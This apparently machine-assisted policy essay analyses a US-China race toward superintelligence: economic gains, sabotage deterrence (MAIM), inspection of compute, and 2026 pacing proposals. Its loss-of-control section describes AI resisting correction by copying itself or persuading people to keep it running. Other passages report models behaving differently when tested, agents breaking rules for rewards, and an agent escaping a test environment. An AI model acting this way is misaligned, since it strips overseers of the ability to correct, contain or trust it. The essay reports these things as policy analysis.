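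In Root's account, both states carry out sabotage rather than only threaten it. According to a related theory, the threat alone would stop both from racing.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay on AGI, argues that such a threat isn't credible without nuclear weapons. If sabotage is that hard, it may also be less tempting than Root's model implies.

The effect of knowing more about rivals also changes in a longer game. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risks when they know more about their rivals. This may not count against inspections, because their teams choose only once, so knowledge can't help anyone catch a cheat. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race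 while both sides are far from AGI. Near the end, it could have the opposite effect, because a follower that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Who is the player?

Most of these models treat the United States and China as two people, each with one set of goals. Roussel and colleagues admit this is a simplification. An American president faces an election every four years and may care more about the next one than about a disaster that might happen later. China's leaders would have to ask whether an American promise to pause would survive a change of president.

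Companies are an even bigger omission. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide the pace of development and can always speed it up by moving resources away from safety. But American labs set much of their own pace and race each other, and in the BIS model companies can overinvest even without a foreign rival. The American and Chinese governments could both prefer a pause while their companies keep racing.

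*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes three reasons why companies go too fast: they are impatient for the benefits, much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others, and they want to beat their competitors. Merging the labs would end the contest between them, but the merged lab could still be impatient and would still put everyone else at risk. The paper also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them towards speed.

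A government that decided to pause would therefore have to make its own companies stop first. Anthropic, for example, needs income from new models to pay for the computing it has already promised to buy. Unless the government covered some of the losses, the company and its lenders would have good reason to fight the decision.

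## How could a race make the world better or worse?

A race would probably bring superintelligence sooner, along with any cures, inventions and extra income it makes possible. It would also leave less time to make the technology safe, and it could frighten a losing state into attacking. Most of the benefits would probably arrive eventually without a race, so racing mainly brings them forward by a few years. Those years could be worth trillions of dollars, but even a small increase in the risk of human extinction would outweigh that gain.

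### Earlier growth and earlier cures

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, estimates how much output a country would lose by forgoing autonomous AI. It compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps human workers and researchers, and growth stays slow because the number of researchers rises slowly and new ideas get harder to find. In "Agent World", AI can do the work itself, and firms run more AI workers as computing gets cheaper. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions.

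| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average size in 2045, with Tool World as 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 3.55 |

The 3.55 overstates the gain in a typical simulation, because a few simulations with explosive growth pull up the average. At the median growth rates, Agent World would end up

(1.046 ÷ 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 1.65

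times as large as Tool World.

Even that figure is partly guesswork. The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing can run, and Sytsma's highest value for this is a thousand times the lowest. The model also assumes that AI is safe, that it can fully replace human workers, that the transition is smooth and that there are no rival countries. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, finds that forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Shenk attributes the gap to disagreements about whether AI's odd weaknesses are temporary, how much institutions will slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation.

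The value of starting a year earlier is the more useful result for a country deciding whether to race. If AI workers start to multiply a year earlier, the gain through 2045 is about 60% of one year's GDP in the median simulation, and between 20% and 380% in nine out of ten simulations. For the American economy in 2026, 60% of GDP is about $20 trillion.

That is a strong reason to hurry, but it can also justify waiting. If loss of control would cost as much as 100 years of GDP, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. If the disaster cost only ten years of GDP, the delay would have to lower the chance by 6 points. Sytsma also finds that a country would be better off giving up autonomous AI until 2045 if the safety or other benefits were worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP. The benefits could easily be that large if the alternative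 carries a real risk of extinction.

The same comparison works for lives. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI-designed medicine could prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year earlier would save 6 million people. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion, so racing to gain that year would, on average, kill more people than it saved if it raised the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Even if the medicine prevented every death, the limit would be only about 0.7 points for each year gained.

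A race might also speed up discoveries more than treatments. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade, but also sceptics who expect procurement and production to slow even brilliant ideas. New drugs also need trials on people, and a smarter designer can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

### Rivals who check each other, or a leader with time to spare

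If two states have similar AI, neither can easily rule the other. A race that ends in a near tie could therefore prevent a single government from dominating the world. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China would get far ahead, partly because of theft.

But a foreign rival does little to protect people from their own government. Two superpowers could each use AI to control their own populations, and each could point to the other as an excuse. Rendall and colleagues add that states that don't put power first may lose influence to states that do. Competition could then lead governments to build AI that is good at gaining power, even if none of them wanted to.

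Aschenbrenner hopes for the opposite outcome, in which the United States gets well ahead and then uses part of its lead to work on safety. A project could stop for six months to fix a dangerous flaw and still be first if it had a one-year lead, but not if it had a one-month lead. A race therefore can't produce this benefit and a close balance of power at the same time.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work. It assumes that China wouldn't attack before the United States succeeded, and that the United States could then either frighten China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that American leaders would want to slow down once they were ahead. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

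Racing gives the United States more room for safety only if it widens the American lead over China. If China speeds up equally in response, the gap stays the same and both countries reach the dangerous stage sooner. A national lead also does little good if several American labs are level with one another, because any lab that stopped would still fall behind the others.

The United States could even create the rival it fears. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that American actors almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to build superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may believe the story but also profit from it.

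### Would a faster race be calmer?

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that moving quickly to AGI could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to it. Each assumes the worst and arms itself, which frightens the others. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving quickly would shorten the period of uncertainty, leaving less time for governments to misjudge each other.

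Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, for example to estimate how sanctions would hurt their own economy or how a rival would respond to a blockade. If both sides used similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other. Companies and governments could run their own systems and share only the testing methods and the format of the results.

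Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to follow their rivals' progress through published tests, computing use and other visible signs. She acknowledges that a state that shows its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival hides its own. Racing also gives both states more to hide, and labs already keep some of their best models unreleased. If racing faster makes states more secretive, the uncertain period will be shorter but more dangerous.

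The timetable has also changed since 2025, when Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. On that assumption, speeding up could have removed a decade or more of uncertainty. If AGI is likely within a few years, speeding up would remove much less, and each month is worth more to people preparing for it. Shared simulations could also fail in a crisis. A simulation might show that attacking now is better than waiting, or both governments might trust the same wrong answer.

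The case for openness is therefore stronger than the case for speed. Published tests and visible computing would reduce uncertainty at any pace.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to stop the rival's project first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning that danger into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each superpower would threaten to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, which would discourage both from starting one. A state could begin with spying and secret sabotage of training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and bomb data centres only as a later resort.

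*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names one red line in particular, a "recursion" in which AI systems design their successors without human help. It argues that states could disrupt such a project because its data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most labs have weak security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

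Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 showed that ordinary weapons can disable such sites. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says debris from a nearby strike damaged the Bahrain site. But Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, Iran attacked the site deliberately to find out how such sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* says American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month.

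These attacks disrupted banks, payments and delivery apps. But they took place during a war that had already begun, and Iran has no nuclear weapons. They show that a state can damage a data centre, but not that China would dare to bomb one in Texas, or that the threat of an attack would make the United States stop a project.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM could work as nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear launch is sudden and unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A rival may not be able to see what a lab has achieved. An attack might fail, or the lab might move its work elsewhere. An attack could also lead to nuclear war, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to nuclear war.

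Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by stopping a project early, so it doesn't need the certain retaliation that nuclear deterrence relies on. They argue that the risk of sabotage is a deterrent whether or not the victim can identify the attacker. They also think a vague red line can be enough. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested them by shutting down the power grid.

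Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a state loses its project whether it gives in or gets sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. This is only partly true, because a state that stops keeps its data centres and can use them for other things. In 2028, a bombing campaign would put about $1.3 trillion of the illustrative project's equipment at risk. But a secret attack that only ruined a training run would destroy far less, and might not deter a state that thought it had a good chance of finishing.

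Timing is the weakest part of the plan. *Refining MAIM*, a critique by MIRI's Abecassis, points out that this kind of deterrence only works if outsiders can detect some level of progress early enough to stop what follows. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of fully autonomous AI research and superintelligence, but Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. AI already does a growing share of the research at frontier labs, so a foreign spy might struggle to tell when that research became fully autonomous. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, governments have very little time to agree on what level of progress would trigger a response.

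MAIM seems more convincing as a description of what a frightened government might consider than as a way to keep the peace. It could still help if fear of sabotage persuaded states to accept inspections. But the United States could instead bury its data centres, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney describe this option as risky, but not obviously riskier than poorly coordinated MAIM. If both superpowers took it, each would know less about the other and have more to fear.

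### Misjudging a crisis

Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war is far from certain. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless computer research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving very quickly. War is more likely because Taiwan, which China claims, produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

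A race could also cause a war that neither side planned. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and a secret cyberattack might have crippled one side's defences without its knowledge, so each side could overestimate its chance of winning. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100 billion to each of them, and a war would cost each side $15 billion. If both know that one has a 70% chance of winning, the stronger side can expect to gain $55 billion from fighting and the weaker one $15 billion. Any deal that gives each side more than that is better for both than war. But if each believes it has the 70% chance, both expect $55 billion, and no division of $100 billion can give them both that much.

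AI could leave less time to correct such mistakes. As weapons get faster, a government may let AI make more decisions, including whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers have promised that humans will stay in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep that promise. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help launch its missiles if its leaders were killed, and a weaker state that was falling behind might want something similar. An enemy could also trick or hack an AI that gives advice in a crisis.

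AI could also prevent wars, for example by helping to monitor arms agreements or giving leaders calmer advice. This is the best part of Kreps's argument. But it requires reliable systems that both sides have tested before a crisis, and rivals in a hurry may not take the time to test them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI can matter more than its capabilities. For example, a state could attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible.

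### Less time to keep control

Rendall and colleagues worry most about loss of control. Developers train an AI by rewarding what it does, but they mostly can't see why it does it. Many goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system with the wrong goal might seem safe until its developers release it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after a shutdown. A superintelligence could therefore resist correction without hating anyone, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or persuading people to leave it running.

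Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least a 50% chance of emerging by 2043. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Racing makes the problem harder to solve because it leaves less time for safety research and takes people and computing power away from it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear defeat might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control". Formal models of a race lead to similar conclusions.

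There is some direct evidence that labs respond to competition. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. He says companies already cut corners on the timing of model releases and on information security. These policies let a lab relax its safeguards when its rivals are least careful, which is also when the public most needs those safeguards.

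The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Labs still published some unflattering results. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra as evidence that frontier models can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently because of it. They also cite two August reports, one by OpenAI and one by METR, on a hacking incident involving AI agents and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In their view, such cases show AI systems knowingly breaking rules to earn rewards. METR's assessment of Anthropic followed in October, but it was heavily redacted.

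Labs still test their models and let outsiders examine them. It is harder to tell whether they would have tested longer or published more without competition, because safety problems can also come from methods that nobody has yet learned to control. Competition has affected politics more visibly. The Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation argue that rules would help America's competitors, so the race gives governments a reason not to require the tests that labs may skip.

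Even competing states have a reason to share safety methods, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think sharing AI safety research could work the same way, even without a treaty. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, and a state in a close race might keep those to itself. Even a good method takes time to apply, so a lab that is weeks from being overtaken may not use it.

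### Who gets the wealth and who is left out?

A race that only a few can afford could leave most of the world dependent on the winners. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which the US government takes over AI development, other governments start their own programmes for fear of being left behind, and the economies of countries that can't keep up suffer. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* lists relative economic and military decline among the dangers for countries that adopt AI too slowly.

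In simulations using Sytsma's model, economies gain little when AI makes up less than a quarter of their research workforce, and much more when it makes up at least 90%. A state that can rent only a few AI workers might therefore miss most of the growth. It could also lose existing income if it earns much of its foreign currency from software or call centres and customers switch to AI.

But Sytsma's model leaves out trade and the spread of technology between countries. A country can use an AI model it didn't train, just as it can use a vaccine it didn't invent. Competing sellers would keep prices down, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. States left out of the race would have much more to fear from a winner that kept its AI secret, or from a few sellers that could cut off their access for political reasons.

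Growth may not reach everyone in the winning country either. In the median case, Agent World is 1.65 times as large as Tool World. If wages made up 60% of income in Tool World, they would have to stay above 36% in Agent World for workers as a group to earn more there. The share could easily fall below that if AI did most of the work, and most people would then depend on taxes, dividends or gifts from whoever owned the machines. An investment bust would also cause losses for people who never owned AI shares.

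States outside the race would still share its dangers. An AI that escaped human control would endanger other countries as well as the one that built it. Hosting American data centres can also make a state a target, as the Emirates and Bahrain found. Many poorer countries would have no share in the project, no say over its safety and little chance of compensation if it went wrong.

### Three possible races

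RAND has explored eight AGI scenarios, and geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves everyone else behind. In "Cold War 2", several countries develop AGI and America's rivals gain power, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large malfunction. The outcome of a real race would also depend on how many projects had funding and how far ahead the leader was.

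Suppose one project is two years ahead and nobody else can pay to catch up. It has time to find and fix dangerous flaws, but nobody outside can force it to. For this to go well, the people running it would have to look for them and pause when they found one. Somebody would also have to pay for the pause, and at the illustrative project's rate for 2027, a year of computing costs $150 billion even if the project earns nothing. Courts, legislators and staff would need enough power to prevent the leader from using AI against its own citizens. Nuclear-armed rivals would have to believe that the project wouldn't disarm them, or they might attack before it finished. The other 95% of the world would depend on the winner's generosity, unless people there already owned shares that the winner was willing to honour.

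If an American and a Chinese project are a month apart, neither can easily dominate the other, but whichever stopped alone would lose the race. A rumour of a breakthrough could start a crisis. This race could go well if each side could see enough of the other's progress to know that the other wasn't about to get far ahead, and if both kept AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They would also need safety methods that work quickly, because either side would lose the race if it used a method that took six months. Other countries might benefit if the two competed to sell them AI, but could suffer badly if each forced its allies to choose a side.

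With five projects within three months of one another, a single ruler is least likely and customers have the most choice. But one careless project could be enough to cause a disaster. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%,

compared with about 10% for two projects and 5% for one. This race could go well if safety methods were so cheap and easy to copy that even the least careful project used them. Defences would also have to be good enough for the other four systems to contain a fifth that went wrong. Otherwise, the best hope might be an early accident that was small enough to survive and frightening enough to make all five stop.

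## Could the few who can pay agree to slow down or build together?

The United States and China could probably agree on some limits, because few projects would have to comply and the largest data centres are too big to hide. Checking compliance would become much harder if better methods let small sites do the same work, or if most progress came from secret research inside the labs. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading American labs called for a slower pace, but the main step the two governments have taken together is a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

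### Why high cost helps

Only a few governments would have to sign an agreement, because only a few could keep paying for a superintelligence project. The supply chain is just as concentrated, so four American chip designers, TSMC, three memory makers and ASML could together tell inspectors where most of the world's best AI chips went.

A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. A government that wanted to build several gigawatts of capacity in secret would have to hide the buildings, the power lines, the heat and an enormous order for scarce chips.

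Smaller sites are much easier to hide. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts doesn't stand out, and it can run about 14,000 H100s. Running for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform

14,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or a little over twice the total for GPT-4. Matching the low estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 10²⁷ FLOP, would take 21 of these sites working together. But suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third every year. After three years, 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough, and a single site could do it. A limit on FLOP would therefore have to get stricter every year just to keep capability where it was, and eventually inspectors would be searching for sites that look like any bank's data centre.

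### What an inspector could check

| Step | What an inspector could check | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips | Factory output, serial numbers, sales records | Smuggled chips, factories that refuse inspection |
| Building data centres | Satellite images, heat, power use, chips on site | Small sites scattered over a country |
| Training | Records of the computation, traffic between chips | Training disguised as work for customers |
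| Research | How much computing it uses, which models do the work | Ideas and results that nobody writes down |
| Finished models | Tests of ability, security around the weights | Copies that thieves already have, models that behave differently in tests |

Counting chips is the most promising check, but the count has to be very accurate. If inspectors lost track of 2% of the world's roughly 42 million H100 equivalents, the missing 840,000 could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than the high estimate for Astra. But those chips would need about 1.2 GW of power, so inspectors might still find them by monitoring electricity use.

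Inspectors could check a lab's training records by repeating small parts of the computation. If a lab had falsified 5% of its records, an inspector who tested 50 random pieces would have a 92% chance of catching at least one false one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But the inspector would need the code and the model itself, which are the lab's most valuable secrets. Training is also getting harder to recognise from outside. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, much of the computation goes into producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

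Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the Perry World House collection, call this problem an arms control "dead zone". Military and civilian AI often run on the same machines, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Nuclear programmes are easier to inspect because their facilities are visible and have few other uses. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. The cartel could reduce the risk of misjudging a rival's weapons, but it wouldn't limit superintelligence, because a civilian system that outperformed a whole research field could design weapons without running on military hardware.

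Research inside a lab is the hardest thing to inspect from outside, so several proposals would put inspectors in the labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

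METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic shows how far such access goes in practice. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed public report could speed up the race it was meant to slow. An inspectorate could read the evidence in private and publish only whether a lab had kept to the limit. But China would be unlikely to accept the word of an American inspector it couldn't question, and neither country would want the other's inspectors to see its best methods.

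Limits on training can't undo the theft of a model. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Counting chips would still help after a theft, because it would limit how many copies the thief could run.

### What the 2026 proposals would limit

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they weren't calling for a slowdown yet. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, within nine hours of one another. More detailed plans followed in November.

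| Proposal | Who must act | What it would limit | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | The US government, with other countries | Nothing yet | The effort would develop the tools |
| Dario Amodei, November | Congress and frontier labs | Use of new models to build the next ones, and dangerous training or releases | Audits, outside tests, evaluators inside labs |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, November | Frontier labs, by agreement | How far AI may exceed human ability | Perplexity scores, with no named inspector |
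| Manchester Compact, November | Governments, through the G20 | No set limit on capability; humans must keep control | Independent checks and disclosure of incidents |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps develop its successor, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in charge.

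During a wait, the lab could continue its research with its older model. Suppose the new model would work twice as fast and finish its successor in 120 days. In a 90-day wait, the older model would do 45 days' worth of the new model's work, so the successor would take 165 days in total. If the new model needed only 60 days, the same wait would extend the total to 105. The rule would therefore slow labs by a larger proportion as AI got better at research. An evaluator inside the lab could check compliance by looking at which model the researchers' agents were using.

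California might impose a similar rule first. On 8 December a state senator introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of computing that the largest developers may use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. They could still sell access to the model during the wait, so they could keep paying their lenders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it covers companies that have spent over $1 billion on frontier research in a year and trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold like this spares small firms, but it could also spare developers that follow the leaders while spending much less, such as Z.ai, which spent only $216 million on research computing in the year to June 2025.

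In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Whether labs could go beyond the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

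Their suggested measure, perplexity, shows how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments. Labs usually work with its logarithm, called loss. OpenAI's loss on a private test made of its own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from

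*e*⁰·⁹⁹ ≈ 2.7 to *e*⁰·⁷⁶ ≈ 2.1.

A small difference in score can correspond to a huge difference in ability, so a lab could gain a lot by slightly misreporting its score.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool, but says it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Loss measures only pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, as The Rupture Brief reports. Each lab also tests its models on different code, so their scores aren't comparable. An outside body could fix this by giving every lab the same secret test, but that wouldn't solve the other problems.

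The British proposal is the least precise and has the widest reach. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and most of the richer middle powers, so nearly everyone who could pay for a superintelligence project would take part in the negotiations. But the G20 works by consensus and can't punish members. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, a compact that took until late 2027 might come too late.

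### Self-interest and the rival that carries on

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves, often to keep out competitors. The charge is plausible, because an audit that costs $20 million would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause. A company that only wanted protection from regulators would probably ask the government to block stricter state laws and limit its liability.

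*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why labs needed government permission to slow down. A lab doesn't need permission to slow down alone. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". But rivals that agreed to hold back products could break competition law, so a joint slowdown might well need the government's approval.

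The US government can already stop some releases. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). But for research, the White House has preferred voluntary promises. In September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's new proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

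Critics of a slowdown also say that China would continue developing AI. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba's superintelligence roadmap and the more than $53 billion of investment behind it. The same objection applies to any lab that could catch up, whatever its government intends.

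Chinese consent matters most for long slowdowns. If each 90-day wait sets an American lab back 45 days, a six-month lead would last for four generations of models, and a three-month lead for two. That assumes Chinese labs keep their pace. Some of them learn from American models, so they would probably slow down a little too. Amodei would also keep or tighten the limits on China's chip supply, and he backs three bills on chip exports. An American slowdown without Chinese consent could therefore allow some months for safety work, but probably not years.

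### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi made a state visit to the United States in September 2026, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei praises the hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. But by 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

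A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a cyberattack. It wouldn't limit what either side builds, though, and it would work only if governments admitted to embarrassing accidents. Still, a year of exchanging honest reports would give two governments a better basis for inspections.

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. The controls give China less reason to accept limits, because a freeze would leave it behind and with fewer chips. The United States could offer China some chips in return for inspections, perhaps with hardware that reports where the chips are. But it couldn't take the chips back if China later expelled the inspectors.

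### One project for both superpowers

The United States and China could build one project together instead of only limiting their separate ones. Their combined GDP is about $53.6 trillion. If they split the illustrative project's $450 billion bill for 2028 in proportion to GDP, the United States would pay $274 billion and China $176 billion, or 0.84% of GDP each. That is slightly more than an Apollo-sized effort. Two rival projects of the same size would cost $900 billion. A joint project could also grow more slowly, because it would have no rival.

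Control would be much harder to share than cost. If all the machines were in one country, its government could seize them. The partners could put half the chips in each country and split the keys to the encrypted weights so that neither could run the model alone. A government that seized the 2028 project's machines on its territory would get about 16 GW of data centres, but no usable model unless it also stole its partner's key. It would still have researchers who knew how to build another model. A failed partnership could therefore leave both sides better prepared to race.

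The project would also have to be the only one of its kind. If American or Chinese labs kept working separately, the project would just be another competitor. So the partners would need nearly the same checks on outside chips and research as they would for a pause.

The two countries could share the benefits by each getting access to every model on the same day, so that neither gained a lead. But checking that nobody used the model to design weapons would be close to impossible. The two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people, and everyone else would depend on what those two chose to share. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide the limits on AI systems, but said it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

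ITER, the fusion project, shows that the United States and China can belong to the same large scientific programme, but fusion reactors don't raise the fear that one country could use them to disarm another. In space, where the military stakes are higher, American law has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China since 2011. A full joint project to build superintelligence therefore looks very unlikely in the next few years. Joint safety research would be a more realistic start because it would require sharing far fewer secrets. OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before it goes further.

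### Pausing, or preparing for the worst

A pause would be simpler because nobody would have to share a model. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop it before then. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

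Even if both countries had good reason to pause, the pause would become less stable the longer it lasted. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, there would be nearly seven times as much of it at the end of a two-year pause on training, and the first country to break the agreement could use it to advance suddenly. A long pause would therefore have to limit chip production as well. A joint project would let useful work continue with less hurry, but it would still lead to superintelligence and its dangers.

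RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that needs no agreement. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. They draw on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, such as submarines that could survive a first strike, which gave both sides less reason to fire early.

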